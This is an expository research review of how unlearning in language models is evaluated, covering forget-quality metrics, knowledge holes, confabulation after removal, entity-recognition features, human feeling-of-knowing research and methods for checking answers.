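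Many automatic scores can miss leaks because they compare wording. One of them, ROUGE-L, measures how much of the reference answer reappears in the same order. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, an unlearned model still replied that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa mainly writes in English, but its ROUGE-L score dropped from 1.00 to 0.20, which looks like successful forgetting. A model that only repeated the word "always" scored close to zero, which looks like even more successful forgetting.

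*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) instead counts a response as a leak if it contains specific information that nobody could infer or guess from the question alone. Applying that rule takes judgement. For example, "Belgian" may not be a leak in Desmet's case, because Desmet is a common surname in Belgium and a model could have guessed the nationality from the name.

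Removal can also damage answers that it was not meant to affect, such as Geoffrey Hinton's birth date in the experiment on Isaac Newton. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such damage in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question whose answer is not in the forget set, and which the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

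One language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, and another graded the tested models' replies from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually means an incomplete reply or gibberish. None of the original models' replies scored 1. After removal, 31.7% did for NPO, 45.7% for RMU and 75.2% for a form of gradient ascent. The RMU model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology, although its score on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

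Ko and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a model to find more questions on which the unlearned models fail. On these questions, 98.7% of the RMU model's replies scored 1. The search kept only questions that had already produced the worst replies, so this figure does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Ko and colleagues took a model that had unlearned harmful replies and tried to repair the side effects by fine-tuning it only on harmless questions it had failed. Its answers to those questions improved, but the share of harmful replies on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with one training loss and to 90% with another. Harmless questions are unlikely to have taught the model harmful answers, so unlearning had probably suppressed many of those answers without erasing them.

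The same kind of damage occurs in models that process images as well as text. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures it with harmless tasks that share only general patterns with the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions. After RMU, the quality of one model's responses to these tasks fell by more than 79%. The paper also counts refusals of harmless requests as damage. Any test that rewards abstention needs a similar check, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a perfect rejection rate.

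Researchers disagree about which failure is worst. *BLADE* (2026) defends its method's occasional strings of meaningless tokens by arguing that obvious nonsense doesn't mislead anyone, but a plausible falsehood might. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* takes nearly the opposite view. It grades replies on whether they are fluent and logical, whatever their content, and whether they differ from the original answer, so a wrong answer such as "London" would meet both requirements.

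Two newer grading schemes favour refusals. *ASRU* (2026), which concerns models that handle images, gives up to five points for a refusal that fits the question, one or two for a wrong guess and none for the correct answer. *Distinguishable Deletion* also gives refusals that fit the question its highest marks for relevance. But it scores made-up content and distance from the truth separately, so a wrong answer such as "London" would lose points for being made up and gain them for being far from the truth.

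### Scoring by resemblance to a model that never knew

TOFU's main measure of forgetting ignores what a model writes. It starts from the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of prepared answers. For a question $q$, Maini and colleagues define it as

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{s(f_1)+s(f_2)+s(f_3)+s(f_4)+s(f_5)}{5\,s(t)},\qquad s(a)=P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

Here $t$ is a paraphrase of the true answer and $f_1$ to $f_5$ are false answers in the same form, all written by GPT-4. The exponent, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, adjusts for length, because longer answers are less probable. One question asks which genre the author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The true answer is historical fiction, and one of the false ones is romance. If the true answer had a probability of 0.6 after the adjustment and the false ones averaged 0.2, the truth ratio would be one third. A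 model that assigned similar probabilities to true and false answers would have a ratio of about 1.

Forget quality compares the unlearned model with a retain-only model. Maini and colleagues calculate both models' truth ratios for every forget-set question and compare the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the forget quality. By convention, a value below 0.05 means the models differ, and a high value means the test detects no difference. Before any removal, a Llama 2 model that had learned all of TOFU scored about $10^{-19}$ on the largest forget set. Retain-only models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared with one another.

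The result depends heavily on which wording of the true answer goes into the ratio. In an experiment in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), gradient ascent on the smallest forget set improved forget quality from about $10^{-21}$ to $10^{-5}$, but the model still reproduced, word for word, the answer that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When the original answers replaced the paraphrases, the score dropped to about $10^{-31}$. The model fails the 0.05 threshold with either wording, so the improvement is misleading only if readers take it as progress.

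A high forget quality is desirable only if the retain-only model's own behaviour is desirable. Cho and colleagues asked such a model about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, whom its training data never mentioned. Its most likely answers were a professional videographer (about 30%), a respected dermatologist in Taipei (about 15%) and a massage therapist. The ten most likely answers all named a profession and together had about 72% of the probability. Two other retain-only models, trained from different random seeds, also favoured several of these answers. Asked to name an author born in Baku on 13 April 1970, a retain-only model answered "Zeynab Nazirova".

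So these retain-only models confabulate, probably because of their training. TOFU's questions come with specific, detailed answers. A model trained on 180 authors learns the facts about them, but it also learns to answer questions about authors with specific facts. Like Zephyr, it already tends to answer before any knowledge is removed.

This helps explain why ULD, which invented a London birthplace for Desmet, scored 0.89 on forget quality, while attention shifting scored 0.17. Forget quality does not penalize the invention. Tan and colleagues conclude that resemblance to a retain-only model is the wrong standard where a refusal, a minimal reply or silence would be better than an invention. They also report that the forgotten tokens were still among the model's five most likely predictions 53% of the time after ULD, compared with 3% after attention shifting.

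Whether forget quality penalizes abstention is less clear. "I don't know" is not one of the six answers in the truth ratio. If a model moves probability to "I don't know" and makes all six answers less likely by a similar factor, the ratio hardly changes. Attention shifting probably scores lower because its balance between true and false answers differs from that of a model that never learned the facts. Its score of 0.17 still passes, since it is above 0.05. The experiment used 100 questions, so scores of 0.89 and 0.17 correspond to maximum gaps of roughly 8 and 16 percentage points between the distributions.

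A newer measure does penalize abstention. Cho and colleagues propose FADE, which samples 100 answers per question from both the unlearned model and the retain-only model and measures how improbable each model's answers are under the other. For the question about the father's profession, one unlearned model generated a reply that its understanding didn't cover the subject. The retain-only model assigned that reply a probability of practically zero. Cho and colleagues therefore count refusals, like gibberish, as a failure to reproduce real ignorance. By this standard, an unlearned model should guess a profession, such as videographer or dermatologist.

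There is still a serious case for judging models by resemblance. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone can tell whether information about a person has gone if the model always abstains. The truth ratio can reveal a model that answers "I don't know" while still assigning the true answer a much higher probability than the false ones. Counting abstentions alone would score that model as a success. Maini and colleagues also admit that gibberish can earn a high forget quality, because a broken model may give true and false answers equally low probabilities. They therefore report forget quality alongside model utility, a combined score on questions the model should still answer. Model utility exposes a model that is broken throughout, but not one that produces gibberish only about the forgotten authors.

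Privacy provides another argument, because an unusual refusal can reveal that a removal took place. Cho and colleagues point out that if an image generator draws in a neutral style only when asked for a Van Gogh, an observer can infer that its makers removed Van Gogh. Similarly, if a language model answers questions about every author except Desmet, an observer may suspect that someone wanted information about her removed.

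That argument depends on how the model answers questions about people who weren't in its training data. If it regularly answers "I don't know", the same answer about Desmet doesn't reveal that anything was removed. Researchers could train a retain-only model to do this by adding questions about unknown authors to its fine-tuning data, with "I don't know" as the answer. An unlearned model could then answer "I don't know" about Desmet and still match the retain-only model.

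## Recognising a name without recalling the facts

A model can answer "I don't know" about the right subjects only if it has an internal signal that distinguishes the subjects it has facts about from those it doesn't. People can make a similar distinction. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still be sure they once learned it, and just as sure they never learned the capital of some obscure province. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for the sense that an answer is in memory even though it hasn't come to mind. Language models contain signals that resemble this feeling. In people, brain damage can make the feeling less accurate without causing amnesia.

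### How researchers test the feeling of knowing

In the usual test, participants first try to recall the answers to a set of questions. For each answer they can't recall, they predict how likely they are to recognise it. They then try to pick the answer from a list. *Emotional Meta-Memories*, a 2015 review, describes predictions made on a scale from 1 to 10 or as a percentage.

Good predictions give higher ratings to the answers that the person goes on to recognise. A common measure of this, called gamma, looks at every pair made up of one recognised answer and one unrecognised answer:

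$$G=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in which the recognised answer had the higher rating, and $D$ is the number in which it had the lower one. Perfect predictions give 1, and random ones average 0. Suppose a person recognises six answers and misses four, which makes 24 pairs. If the ratings put 18 pairs in the right order and 6 in the wrong order, gamma is 0.5. Gamma measures only the ordering, so it can miss overconfidence. Someone who rates everything 9 or 10 can still score well if the 10s go to the answers they recognise.

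*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reports two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, in which the feeling of knowing an unrecalled answer was a fairly accurate guide to whether the person would recognise it. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think a monitoring mechanism detects the answer in memory before the person retrieves it. Koriat (1995) argues instead that people have no such access, and infer that they know an answer from how much partial information comes to mind. For example, someone trying to name the composer of an opera might think of "Italian", "nineteenth century" and "starts with D", and feel close to the answer. On this account, the feeling is usually accurate only because most of the partial information that comes to mind is correct.

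Some evidence supports the last point. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, tested 26 people and found that the more accurate their partial knowledge was, the more likely they were to recognise the answer afterwards. According to *Emotional Meta-Memories*, familiarity with the words in the question also contributes to the feeling of knowing. Koriat (1998), in *Metamemory*, warns that these shortcuts sometimes produce serious mismatches between what people feel they know and what they do know, and that people generally trust the feeling.

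The two views imply different results for unlearning, if either carries over to models. If a mechanism detects the stored answer directly, erasing a fact should also erase the sign that the model has it, and the model could then abstain. If the sign depends on partial information and familiar words, erasing the fact isn't enough to remove it. A model that has lost Isaac Newton's birthplace still has much other information about him, all of which would suggest that it can answer.

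### Patients who misjudge their own memory

Hirst and colleagues suggested that Korsakoff patients might be poor judges of their own memory, and Shimamura and Squire tested the idea in 1986 by comparing them with other people who had amnesia. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, a review, reports that the two groups had equally good recognition memory, but the Korsakoff patients' feeling-of-knowing judgements were less accurate. Worse memory therefore can't explain the difference in accuracy.

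The location of the damage may explain this. Korsakoff syndrome severely shrinks the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, but it also shrinks the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, so this comparison alone can't show that the frontal damage is responsible. Later studies cited in the review found inaccurate judgements in people with frontal damage but no amnesia, which makes that explanation more likely.

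Schnyer and colleagues narrowed the location by comparing where patients' injuries overlapped. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the right prefrontal cortex had less accurate feelings of knowing, but their confidence judgements were intact. So sensing that an answer is in memory may be partly separate from checking an answer that has already come to mind.

This evidence does not show that an inaccurate feeling of knowing causes confabulation. A patient whose predictions are nearly random could be too cautious about some questions and too confident about others, and only the overconfidence would encourage a false answer. But these patients do show that a person's memory and their sense of what is in it can fail separately. An unlearned model would be at risk of confabulating if it lost the facts but kept its sense of familiarity.

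### Signals for known and unknown names

Names are strong cues for language models. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked models whether one statement followed from another. For instance, "George Bush resided in Texas" doesn't imply that Bush is a politician from Texas. Three large models of the time were roughly twice as likely to accept a conclusion that didn't follow if they had separately judged it true. The researchers concluded that models use names as "indices" to memorized text, even when the task doesn't call for memory.

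In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for how models internally represent recognising a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers infer what it represents from the texts that activate it.

They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, for details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, counted it as unknown if every detail was wrong, and discarded the names in between. They then scored every feature by how much more often it was active on known names, reading the activations at the last token of the name:

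$$s^{\text{known}}=f^{\text{known}}-f^{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f^{\text{known}}$ is the share of prompts with known names on which the feature is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ is the same share for unknown names. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown names. To find features that work for names in general, they chose the ones with the highest minimum score across the four types.

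The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. A known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and an unknown-name feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", which is not a Beatles song. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

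A feature can be active on unknown names without having any effect on the answer, so Ferrando and colleagues also changed the features directly. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it declined for lack of information. While the model processed each question, they added a multiple of a feature's direction $d$ to the activations $x$:

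$$x^{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d$$

The unmodified model declined to answer some of the questions. Adding the unknown-name feature made it decline almost all of them. When the researchers instead altered the weights so that no layer could write in that feature's direction, the model declined far fewer.

Adding the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly. The paper gives an example of the expected effect, in which the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but made up an answer when the known-name feature was added. This is much weaker evidence than there is for the unknown-name feature. A shortage of abstentions to remove can't explain the small effect, because blocking the unknown-name feature removed many. The effects were also less pronounced in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Llama 3.1 8B.

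The same experiments suggest that these signals affect how strongly the model attends to a name. When a model retrieves a fact, components called attention heads in its later layers move details from the name to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Adding the unknown-name feature reduced these heads' attention to the name, and adding the known-name feature increased it. If the known-name feature still activated after the facts were removed, it would therefore keep directing the heads to a name that lacked the correct details.

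Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version of Gemma, which had only learned to predict text, but the same features influenced whether the chat version declined to answer. The researchers suggest that chat training adapted an existing mechanism. If so, a model first learns to recognise names and only later learns to decline when it doesn't recognise one, and some models may never learn the second step properly.

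When the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features had less effect, shifting the answer only slightly. This is another reason to distrust follow-up questions like those Gu and colleagues used to check whether unlearned models maintained their rejections.

Researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, which tracks how features activate or suppress one another as the model produces an answer. By default, a pathway in this model makes it more likely to say that it can't answer. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a later forum post, summarises the finding that features for known entities suppress this default. The Anthropic researchers suspect that many false answers arise when the model recognises a name and mistakenly suppresses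 the default, although it lacks the fact.

Ferrando and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B only in English, and the forum post also extends their work to other languages. It uses transcoders, a tool related to sparse autoencoders, and finds entity features shared across languages in layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the features still influenced the answer. This is a single example, but it suggests that the mechanism can work even when the model's facts about a familiar subject are wrong.

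### When a model ignores the signal

A model can contain a clear signal that a name is unfamiliar and still answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish chat models from the Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test covered Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names in each category. The prompt asked the model to say in one sentence who or what the subject was.

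Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread over the neurons of an MLP layer just before the answer began. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, one of the two measures is

$$\text{IPR}=\sum_i p_i^2,\qquad p_i=\frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

The inverse participation ratio is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and $1/n$ if $n$ neurons share it equally. A second measure, the entropy of the distribution of activity across neurons, rises as activity spreads. Unfamiliar names tended to produce more widely spread activity.

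The results use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen famous name and a randomly chosen invented one in the right order. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Without ties, AUROC equals $(G+1)/2$, where $G$ is the gamma used in studies of people. Both statistics show only that information is present, not whether the model or person uses it.

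The better of the two measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every category and model. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, reached 0.99 to 1.00. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates these scores, so Brzezinka repeated the whole procedure with shuffled labels, which seldom produced scores above about 0.74.

The models seem to have been reacting to unfamiliarity and not only to strange spellings. The measures separated famous names from real, obscure ones just as well, at 0.96 to 1.00, and spelling can hardly explain that. Spelling probably contributes something, though, because for athletes the measures also separated obscure names from invented ones, at 0.70 to 0.82, although the models should have known almost nothing about either group.

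Brzezinka then collected five answers from each model about each of the 126 athletes, for a total of 2,520. Two thirds of these answers were about obscure or invented people. The models declined to answer twice and hedged once. Both refusals came from the largest model.

A model can still decline to answer when told to use one sentence, though the instruction may have made this less likely. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, compared with 7 of the 42 famous ones. Brzezinka concludes that Bielik's behaviour comes from its tuning, which is plausible, but the two model families also differ in other ways. A smaller Gemma-4 model did not decline all five times for any athlete and had a weaker familiarity signal, so model size or signal strength may also matter.

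Zephyr may be like Bielik. It seldom abstained even before any knowledge was removed, but this doesn't prove that it lacked an internal sign of missing knowledge, because training may never have connected that sign to abstaining.

Experiments on monkeys offer a rough biological parallel. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Neuroscience and the Awareness of Ignorance* reports a study in which researchers temporarily inactivated spots in macaques' area 10, at the very front of the frontal lobes. The monkeys' confidence judgements got worse for items they had not seen, but not for items they had seen. They could still tell new items from repeated ones, but no longer used that information properly when judging their own memory.

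### Removed subjects and invented subjects

Together, the findings in patients and models suggest a prediction. If a removal method takes away the facts about a subject but leaves the known-entity signal, the model should confabulate more often about that subject than about one that never existed:

| Subject | Facts | Known-entity signal | Expected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and not removed | Present | Active | Correct answer |
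| Removed, signal intact | Missing | Active | Confabulation |
| Removed, signal lost | Missing | Inactive | Abstention |
| Invented | Missing | Inactive | Abstention |

The table assumes a model that normally abstains when the signal is inactive, as Gemma-4-12B often does. Bielik should confabulate about both removed and invented subjects, so comparing the two would reveal nothing about the signal.

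The prediction also assumes that the signal can remain after the facts are erased, which isn't certain. Ferrando and colleagues defined known names by whether the model could recall details about them, so familiar names and retrievable facts always occurred together in their data. If a model computes the signal from those facts, erasing them will also switch off the signal, and the model should abstain. The dispute over the feeling of knowing is similarly about whether that feeling depends on retrieving facts.

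Results from the smallest Bielik model weakly suggest that familiarity needs few reliable facts. Under the stricter of two grading rules, none of its answers about the 42 famous athletes was fully correct, but its activations still separated them from invented athletes with a score of 0.95. However, most of its errors added false achievements to a correct identity, so it still had some facts about these people. A thorough removal might leave none.

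Whether the signal survives probably depends on the removal method. ULD is the clearest case because it subtracts a helper's scores but leaves the original model unchanged, so that model processes the name exactly as before. The signal must survive, and so should any suppression of "I don't know" that it causes. If the helper's scores for an invented name are nearly flat, the model should abstain on that name as often as it did originally. ULD should therefore produce a large gap in abstention between removed and invented subjects. Its made-up answer that Evelyn Desmet was born in London fits this prediction, but the habit of answering that TOFU teaches could also explain it.

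The effects of gradient ascent and NPO are harder to predict, because their losses don't directly constrain the activations at the name. Training could make the true answer less likely by changing only the later layers, which would leave the signal in the middle layers intact. But when the forget set has many questions about one person, training could instead change how the model processes the name, which would make all the true answers less likely at once and could destroy the signal. NPO seems more likely than gradient ascent to leave recognition intact, because its updates shrink during training.

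RMU pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random vector, so it should disrupt any signal at the layer it targets or later. The effect depends on what triggers abstention in the model. A model like Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default unless it recognises the name, so losing the known-entity signal should make it abstain more. In Gemma 2, the unknown-name feature promotes abstention, and a random vector is unlikely to activate it, so RMU could leave the model without a signal that the name is either known or unknown.

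Training on "I don't know" replies probably leaves both the facts and the recognition signal intact and teaches the model to override them. The prediction doesn't apply to questions that resemble the training, because the model should abstain on those regardless of the signal. Training on substitute facts is also a poor test, because it can produce false answers whether or not the model still recognises the name.

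To test the prediction, researchers could measure the signal before and after removal. Gemma 2 2B would be convenient because it abstains on some unknown names and its features are already identified. The forget set should contain real basketball players the model knows well from its original training. The fictitious authors in TOFU are less suitable because the model learns about them only in fine-tuning, so their names may not activate the known-name feature in the same way. Researchers would need to compare the removed players with famous players who were not removed, obscure players and invented ones. Questions about removed players should count only if the model answered them correctly before the removal and no longer does.

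A sparse autoencoder fitted to the original model may no longer measure the recognition signal accurately after unlearning, which can shift the model's activations. One solution is to train a new probe on the unlearned model, using only the retained and invented players, and then apply it to the removed ones. If the probe classifies removed players as known and the model confabulates about them more than about invented players, the prediction holds. If the probe classifies them as unknown and the model still confabulates about them more, the confabulation must have another cause, perhaps damage to the link between recognition and abstention.

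Researchers could then test whether the missing signal causes the confabulation by adding the unknown-name feature while the unlearned model processes a removed player's name. If the model declines to answer, the feature can still trigger abstention, and the false answers probably occurred because the model processed the name as familiar. If it continues to confabulate, restoring the feature is not enough to make it abstain.

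## Checking an answer before giving it

A model that treats a removed subject as familiar could still avoid a false reply by checking its answer before giving it. Many theories attribute confabulation in patients to a failure of retrieval monitoring, the process of checking a candidate memory for truth and relevance before acting on it or reporting it. The theories differ on what the check looks for and whether it is deliberate. These differences matter for models because a check that starts only when something seems doubtful can't stop a false answer that the model treats as certain.

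### Describing, searching and editing

Burgess and Tim Shallice (1996) developed a model of memory in which a person forms a description of what they are looking for, uses it to search memory, and then edits what comes back. They based the model on a detailed analysis of what healthy volunteers said while recalling recent everyday events.

Suppose a friend asks a man where he spent last New Year's Eve. His description might be "a party, in winter, within the past year". The search retrieves a party at his brother's flat. At the editing stage, he remembers that his brother moved abroad three years ago, so he rejects the memory and searches again.

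Faults at different points should produce different errors. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Constructive Memory* (2022) explains that a cue can match stored experiences other than the one a person wants, so a vague description may bring back details of the wrong event. Faulty editing would let contradictions through. One confabulating patient, HW, held beliefs about his marriages that did not fit the ages of his children. Burgess argues that the different patterns of error in confabulating patients fit damage to different components.

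The claim that Benedetto Varchi was born in New York looks like an editing failure. New York is the right type of answer because it is a place where people are born. But if the model retained the information that Varchi died in 1565, it had what it needed to reject that answer.

In a review of the clinical theories, Schnider (2003) objects that accounts of this kind don't specify what criteria the brain would use to decide whether a memory is true, or explain why some patients mistake the past for the present. The first objection also applies to models. A model can detect the New York error by comparing it with a date, but if the false birthplace were Siena, the model might have no information that contradicts it.

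### The feeling of rightness

The psychologist Morris Moscovitch distinguishes automatic recall, in which a cue brings a memory straight to mind, from strategic retrieval, in which a person guides the search and evaluates the result. In the version he developed with Asaf Gilboa and colleagues, the evaluation begins with a quick, intuitive "feeling of rightness", and a slower, deliberate check against other knowledge may follow. According to NeuronUP's *Confabulations vol II theoretical models*, the theory holds that strategic retrieval often fails to start in patients who confabulate. The theory also allows for other failures, so it covers both provoked and spontaneous confabulation.

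A treatment trial offers some support. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports that patients confabulated less after treatment, were less certain of the few confabulations that remained, and became more aware of their memory problems. The researchers reason that patients could not have recovered within three weeks if the injury had destroyed their checking processes, so they must still have had these processes but not used them.

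Their explanation is that people check a memory deliberately when something makes them uncertain, for example when two memories compete. They suggest that this early competition doesn't happen in confabulating patients, so the first memory seems right and no doubt prompts a deliberate check. The improvement is evidence that some patients can regain control over their answers, but the trial doesn't show whether better checking gave patients insight into their condition or insight improved their checking.

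The confabulations of a patient known as M.L. are hard to explain as failures of memory retrieval. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a comparison of M.L. with five healthy people and two patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate. M.L. confabulated just as often on easy questions as on hard ones, whereas a retrieval problem should have produced more confabulation on the hard ones. She described boarding a ship in Lyons, an inland city, and sailing to Great Britain. When the researchers asked what job the sister of the poet Baudelaire had, which nobody could be expected to know, she replied "tailor", while the others said they didn't know.

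Most confabulating patients seem to respond differently from M.L. to impossible questions. Schnider and colleagues asked patients about things that do not exist, with the questions "Where is Premola?", "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a waterknube?" The confabulating patients were no more likely to invent an answer than people with amnesia who did not confabulate. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites similar results for questions such as who was president of Mexico in 1975, and presents them as evidence against the old idea that patients confabulate to fill gaps in memory.

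Models may show the same two patterns. The Bielik models, which answered nearly every question about invented athletes, resemble M.L. A model that abstains on invented subjects but makes up answers about subjects removed from its knowledge would resemble Schnider's patients. On the strategic retrieval account, this second pattern would arise because invented subjects bring up no answer, while removed ones still bring up answers that seem right.

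### Filtering out the past

Schnider's own theory has the strongest experimental support. He proposes that the orbitofrontal cortex marks memories that don't belong to the present, and does so before a person is aware of their content. He calls this reality filtering. It does not assess whether a memory is true. The retired psychiatrist who tried to leave therapy to see her patients had once had patients, so her memories were accurate but no longer relevant.

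Schnider and colleagues tested this by showing people a long series of pictures, some of which appeared more than once. In the first run, participants had to point out each repeated picture, which they could do by noticing that it looked familiar. An hour later, the researchers showed them the same pictures in a different order, telling them to forget the first run and report only pictures repeated within the second. Participants could no longer rely on familiarity, because every picture was already familiar from the first run.

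Most patients with severe amnesia did poorly in the first run, whether or not they confabulated. In the second run, healthy people and the amnesic patients who did not confabulate did about as well as in the first. But every spontaneous confabulator had a larger increase in false positives than anyone in the other two groups. They kept reporting that a picture had already appeared in the second run when they had seen it only in the first.

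This result could mean that the patients store new information too weakly for it to compete with older memories, or that they fail to suppress the older memories. Weak storage should make them miss genuine repetitions, while failed suppression should increase their false positives from run to run. In further experiments with repeated runs, false positives rose sharply, which Schnider takes as evidence that the filter works by exclusion.

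Spontaneous confabulators did no worse than other patients with equally severe amnesia on common tests of executive function, which covers planning, selective attention and the ability to hold back a response. Some other studies had found that patients with worse executive function confabulated more, but Schnider points out that they did not distinguish between forms of confabulation. Executive scores also did not track recovery, but among eight patients whom his team followed for five years, performance in the second run returned to normal only in those who stopped confabulating.

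Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that the filter acts quickly. A picture that was new to the second run but familiar from the first produced a distinctive electrical response after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before recognition of the content, which Schnider places at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Gilboa and colleagues devised a task in which people must notice that an item only resembles one they saw earlier. This task also produced a signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but with the opposite polarity. The brain may therefore have separate early checks for whether a memory belongs to the present and whether it matches what happened.

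Schnider links reality filtering to extinction, the process by which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer brings a reward. In one experiment, patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulating patients learned the rule as well as other people with amnesia, but found it harder to change their choice when the target stopped appearing on that face. They therefore seem to correct their beliefs too little when a prediction fails.

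A 74-year-old retired businessman is an apparent counterexample. Shanks, McGeown and colleagues report in *Awareness and confabulation* that he spontaneously described fantastic exploits and magical powers. Yet he scored within the normal range on a continuous recognition test of the ability to suppress irrelevant items, and on a test of remembering where he had encountered words. His case shows that spontaneous confabulation can occur without a deficit on such tests. It is weaker evidence against Schnider's narrower claim, which concerns patients who act on false ideas derived mostly from real habits, because magical powers don't fit that description well.

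A greater limitation for models is that performance on the repeated-picture task did not predict provoked confabulation. Schnider and colleagues measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words and ideas that patients added when recalling word lists and stories. Patients who added more also tended to recall more correct words and to produce words more fluently. Schnider suggests that provoked confabulation is an unwanted effect of recalling more.

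The best-supported clinical theory therefore applies to the kind of confabulation that is less relevant to unlearned models. A question about an author's birthplace also involves no present situation that a model could confuse with a past one. A model whose weights stay fixed while it answers cannot learn from a failed expectation in the way that extinction requires. The strategic retrieval theory is the better source of predictions, although the evidence for it is weaker.

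### Ways to check a model's answer

In ordinary text generation, no later step has to approve the tokens a model picks. Something in the model's layers may still act as a check before the answer appears, and researchers can add an external check.

One such check is self-evaluation, in which the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and measures the probability of "yes". Brzezinka cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. But Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that models gave inaccurate figures when asked to state their confidence as a number, so the paper uses the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" instead.

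A model evaluates its own answer with the same weights that produced it. If a removal method has made London the model's most likely answer for Evelyn Desmet's birthplace, it may also have made the model likely to confirm the mistake by saying "yes" when asked whether she was born in London.

Gu and colleagues measured how often models agreed with their own answers to common-sense questions, which the removal was not meant to affect. The original Zephyr model agreed 87.88% of the time. After RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations, it agreed 89.63% of the time, so RMU did not make the model inconsistent on retained subjects. But agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that approved every one of its answers would score 100% even if some were wrong.

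A second method is to train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong. Brzezinka traces this approach to work by Azaria and Mitchell in 2023. Orgad and colleagues later found that information about whether an answer is wrong is concentrated in the tokens that state it, and that probes trained on one set of questions often fail on another. A probe trained before unlearning might likewise fail on the altered model.

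The third method, semantic entropy, compares several answers to the same question. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper that built on earlier work. The researcher samples a number of answers and groups those that mean the same thing, which requires that each implies the other. If $P(c)$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy in bits is

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_c P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

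Suppose we ask a model five times where Desmet was born. Three answers name London in different words, one names Paris and one names Ghent. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is about 1.37 bits. It would be 0 if all five answers named London and about 2.32 if each named a different city. Grouping by meaning prevents "She was born in London" and "Her birthplace is London" from counting as disagreement.

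Measuring the entropy of repeated answers works because a model that lacks a fact often gives a different false answer each time. It fails when the model repeats the same false answer, since five identical answers have the same entropy whether they are true or false.

### Errors about familiar subjects

These checks are better at detecting an unfamiliar subject than a false answer about a familiar one. Brzezinka compared the two tasks in the Bielik models. The measures of spread-out activity distinguished famous athletes from invented ones well, but they were much worse at separating correct from incorrect answers about the famous athletes. On that second task, they did no better than the entropy of the answer's first token.

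There were many errors to detect. Under the strict grading rule, the largest model answered correctly all five times for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes. A more lenient rule, which allowed harmless omissions and cut-off answers, raised this to 33.

Semantic entropy showed the opposite pattern to the activity measures. It separated famous from invented athletes only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, but reached 0.87 at best in detecting errors about the famous ones. It also required five answers for each question. The moderate scores may be partly due to this small sample, because five answers grouped by meaning have only seven possible combinations of group sizes, so the method can give only seven different values. The smaller models also made up achievements for famous athletes, which probably made their answers about those athletes vary too.

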